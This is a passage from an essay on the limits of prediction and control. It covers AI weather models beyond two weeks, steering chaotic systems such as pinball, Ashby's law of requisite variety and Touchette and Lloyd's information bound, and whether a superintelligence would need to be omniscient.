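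How far ahead anyone can predict therefore depends on what they want to know. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* similarly argues that the two-week limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere, and that slower-changing features remain predictable for longer. Still, the evidence so far doesn't include a month-long forecast made before the weather occurred. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, report that AI models do very well up to about 15 days. When they ran nine of them for a year, the failures included forecasts that became numerically unstable, drifted or stopped following the seasons. AI has made forecasts somewhat better and greatly reduced the computing they need, but it hasn't clearly extended them past the two-week limit.

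### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger and Johnson's argument is weakest where they infer poor performance from poor prediction. Heninger concedes that professional pinball players do well by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers.

Commenters on the essay's LessWrong version, *The Power of Intelligence*, made this point more generally. People deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, which doesn't require a long forecast. One commenter argued that chaotic systems can also be steered, because a tiny push in the right place has large effects later. Others replied that the steering has to continue, since a chaotic system soon leaves its intended path once the agent loses contact with it. Opponents who react quickly can also cancel a small push before it grows.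 Another commenter pointed out that people already manipulate one another without being superintelligent.

In the pinball example, a player would need to know the ball's position about 10⁶⁹⁹ times more precisely than the size of a disk to predict 1,000 bounces, which is impossible. But a player who can see the ball and nudge it after every bounce can keep the game going indefinitely, because they only have to cancel one fivefold growth in error at a time. This takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce.

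### Requisite variety and the value of a bit

Control has limits of its own. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, formulated the law of requisite variety. It holds that a regulator needs at least as much variety in its responses as it wants to remove from the outcomes. In bits,

$$H(\text{outcome}) \ge H(\text{disturbance}) - H(\text{response})$$

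The law assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Suppose a disturbance turns a dial by 0 to 7 notches, each equally likely, and an operator wants to return it to zero. The disturbance has an entropy of 3 bits. An operator who can turn the dial back by either 0 or 4 notches can at best narrow its final position to four possibilities, which leaves 2 bits of entropy. The operator needs eight different responses to remove all the uncertainty.

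Ashby's law concerns what a controller can do. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, add a limit based on what it knows. If $X$ is the state of the system and $C$ is the controller's choice of action, then

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X; C)$$

The left side is the reduction in the system's entropy. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that a controller could achieve without observing the system, from any starting distribution, and $I(X;C)$ is the information that the controller's choice carries about the system's state. Each bit of information from observation therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. The bound holds because observing the system lowers the average uncertainty by $I(X;C)$, and the chosen action can then lower it by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$.

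| Who or what controls the dial | Information used | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who can't see it | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| An operator who sees only whether it is at 4 or above | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| An operator who sees it but can turn it only 0 or 4 notches | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| An operator who sees it and can turn it any distance | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| A spring that always returns it to zero | 0 bits | 0 bits |

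The spring achieves perfect control without any information, because every starting position leads to the same final position. Roofs and sea walls work similarly. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore restricts intelligent control only where methods that use no information fail.

Chaotic systems are one such case. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every available action lets errors grow, a controller must gather information at least as fast as the growing errors make it out of date. The figure of 2.3 bits per bounce comes from this requirement. Their theorem covers a single action, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions later results for repeated actions. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies similar ideas to turbulence, which is strongly chaotic, and reduces drag by counteracting the flow at a wall.

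A controller can remove all uncertainty about an outcome and still fail, as when a dial always ends up at 5 but 5 is the wrong setting. The theorem also counts only information about the state that the controller is trying to change. Choosing the best of a million plans can take as few as 20 bits, but the millions of bits that a camera supplies every second may all be irrelevant to that choice. The energy needed to gather the bits is an even looser limit.

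### Better than people or all-knowing

Heninger and Johnson present their argument as a challenge to the idea that there is ample room for AI to exceed human ability. One commenter on *The Power of Intelligence* objected that whether AI can exceed human ability is a separate question from whether it can be omniscient. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal, could not predict a chaotic system for long, but it would still be far more capable than humanity. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe superintelligence as more capable than large human organisations but not omnipotent. None of the limits in this section rules out such a system.

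The limits can help identify tasks on which AI would have little advantage. Neither a person nor a superintelligence could predict the 20th bounce of Heninger's pinball, for example. But even where the limit on performance is only a little above human level, a small advantage may be decisive, because a competitor only has to beat its rivals. A trader whose forecasts are slightly better than everyone else's can make a lot of money in a mostly unpredictable market.

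The limits also show where rapid growth in computing would matter least. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold over a decade. If a code-breaker became that much faster, trying every 128-bit key would still take about a thousand years, and making the key 33 bits longer would cancel the gain. The same growth could transform a field where difficulty doesn't rise exponentially and the necessary data already exist.

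Where the data don't exist, somebody has to collect them. titotal thinks an AI could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results, but not without them. A real AI system starts with much of the scientific literature instead of three frames of an apple, so it may find a lot that people have missed in existing results. Beyond that, its progress depends on how fast it can run new experiments. If a drug's side effects take three years to appear and nothing in the existing data points to them, the trial has to last three years, even if an AI designed the drug.
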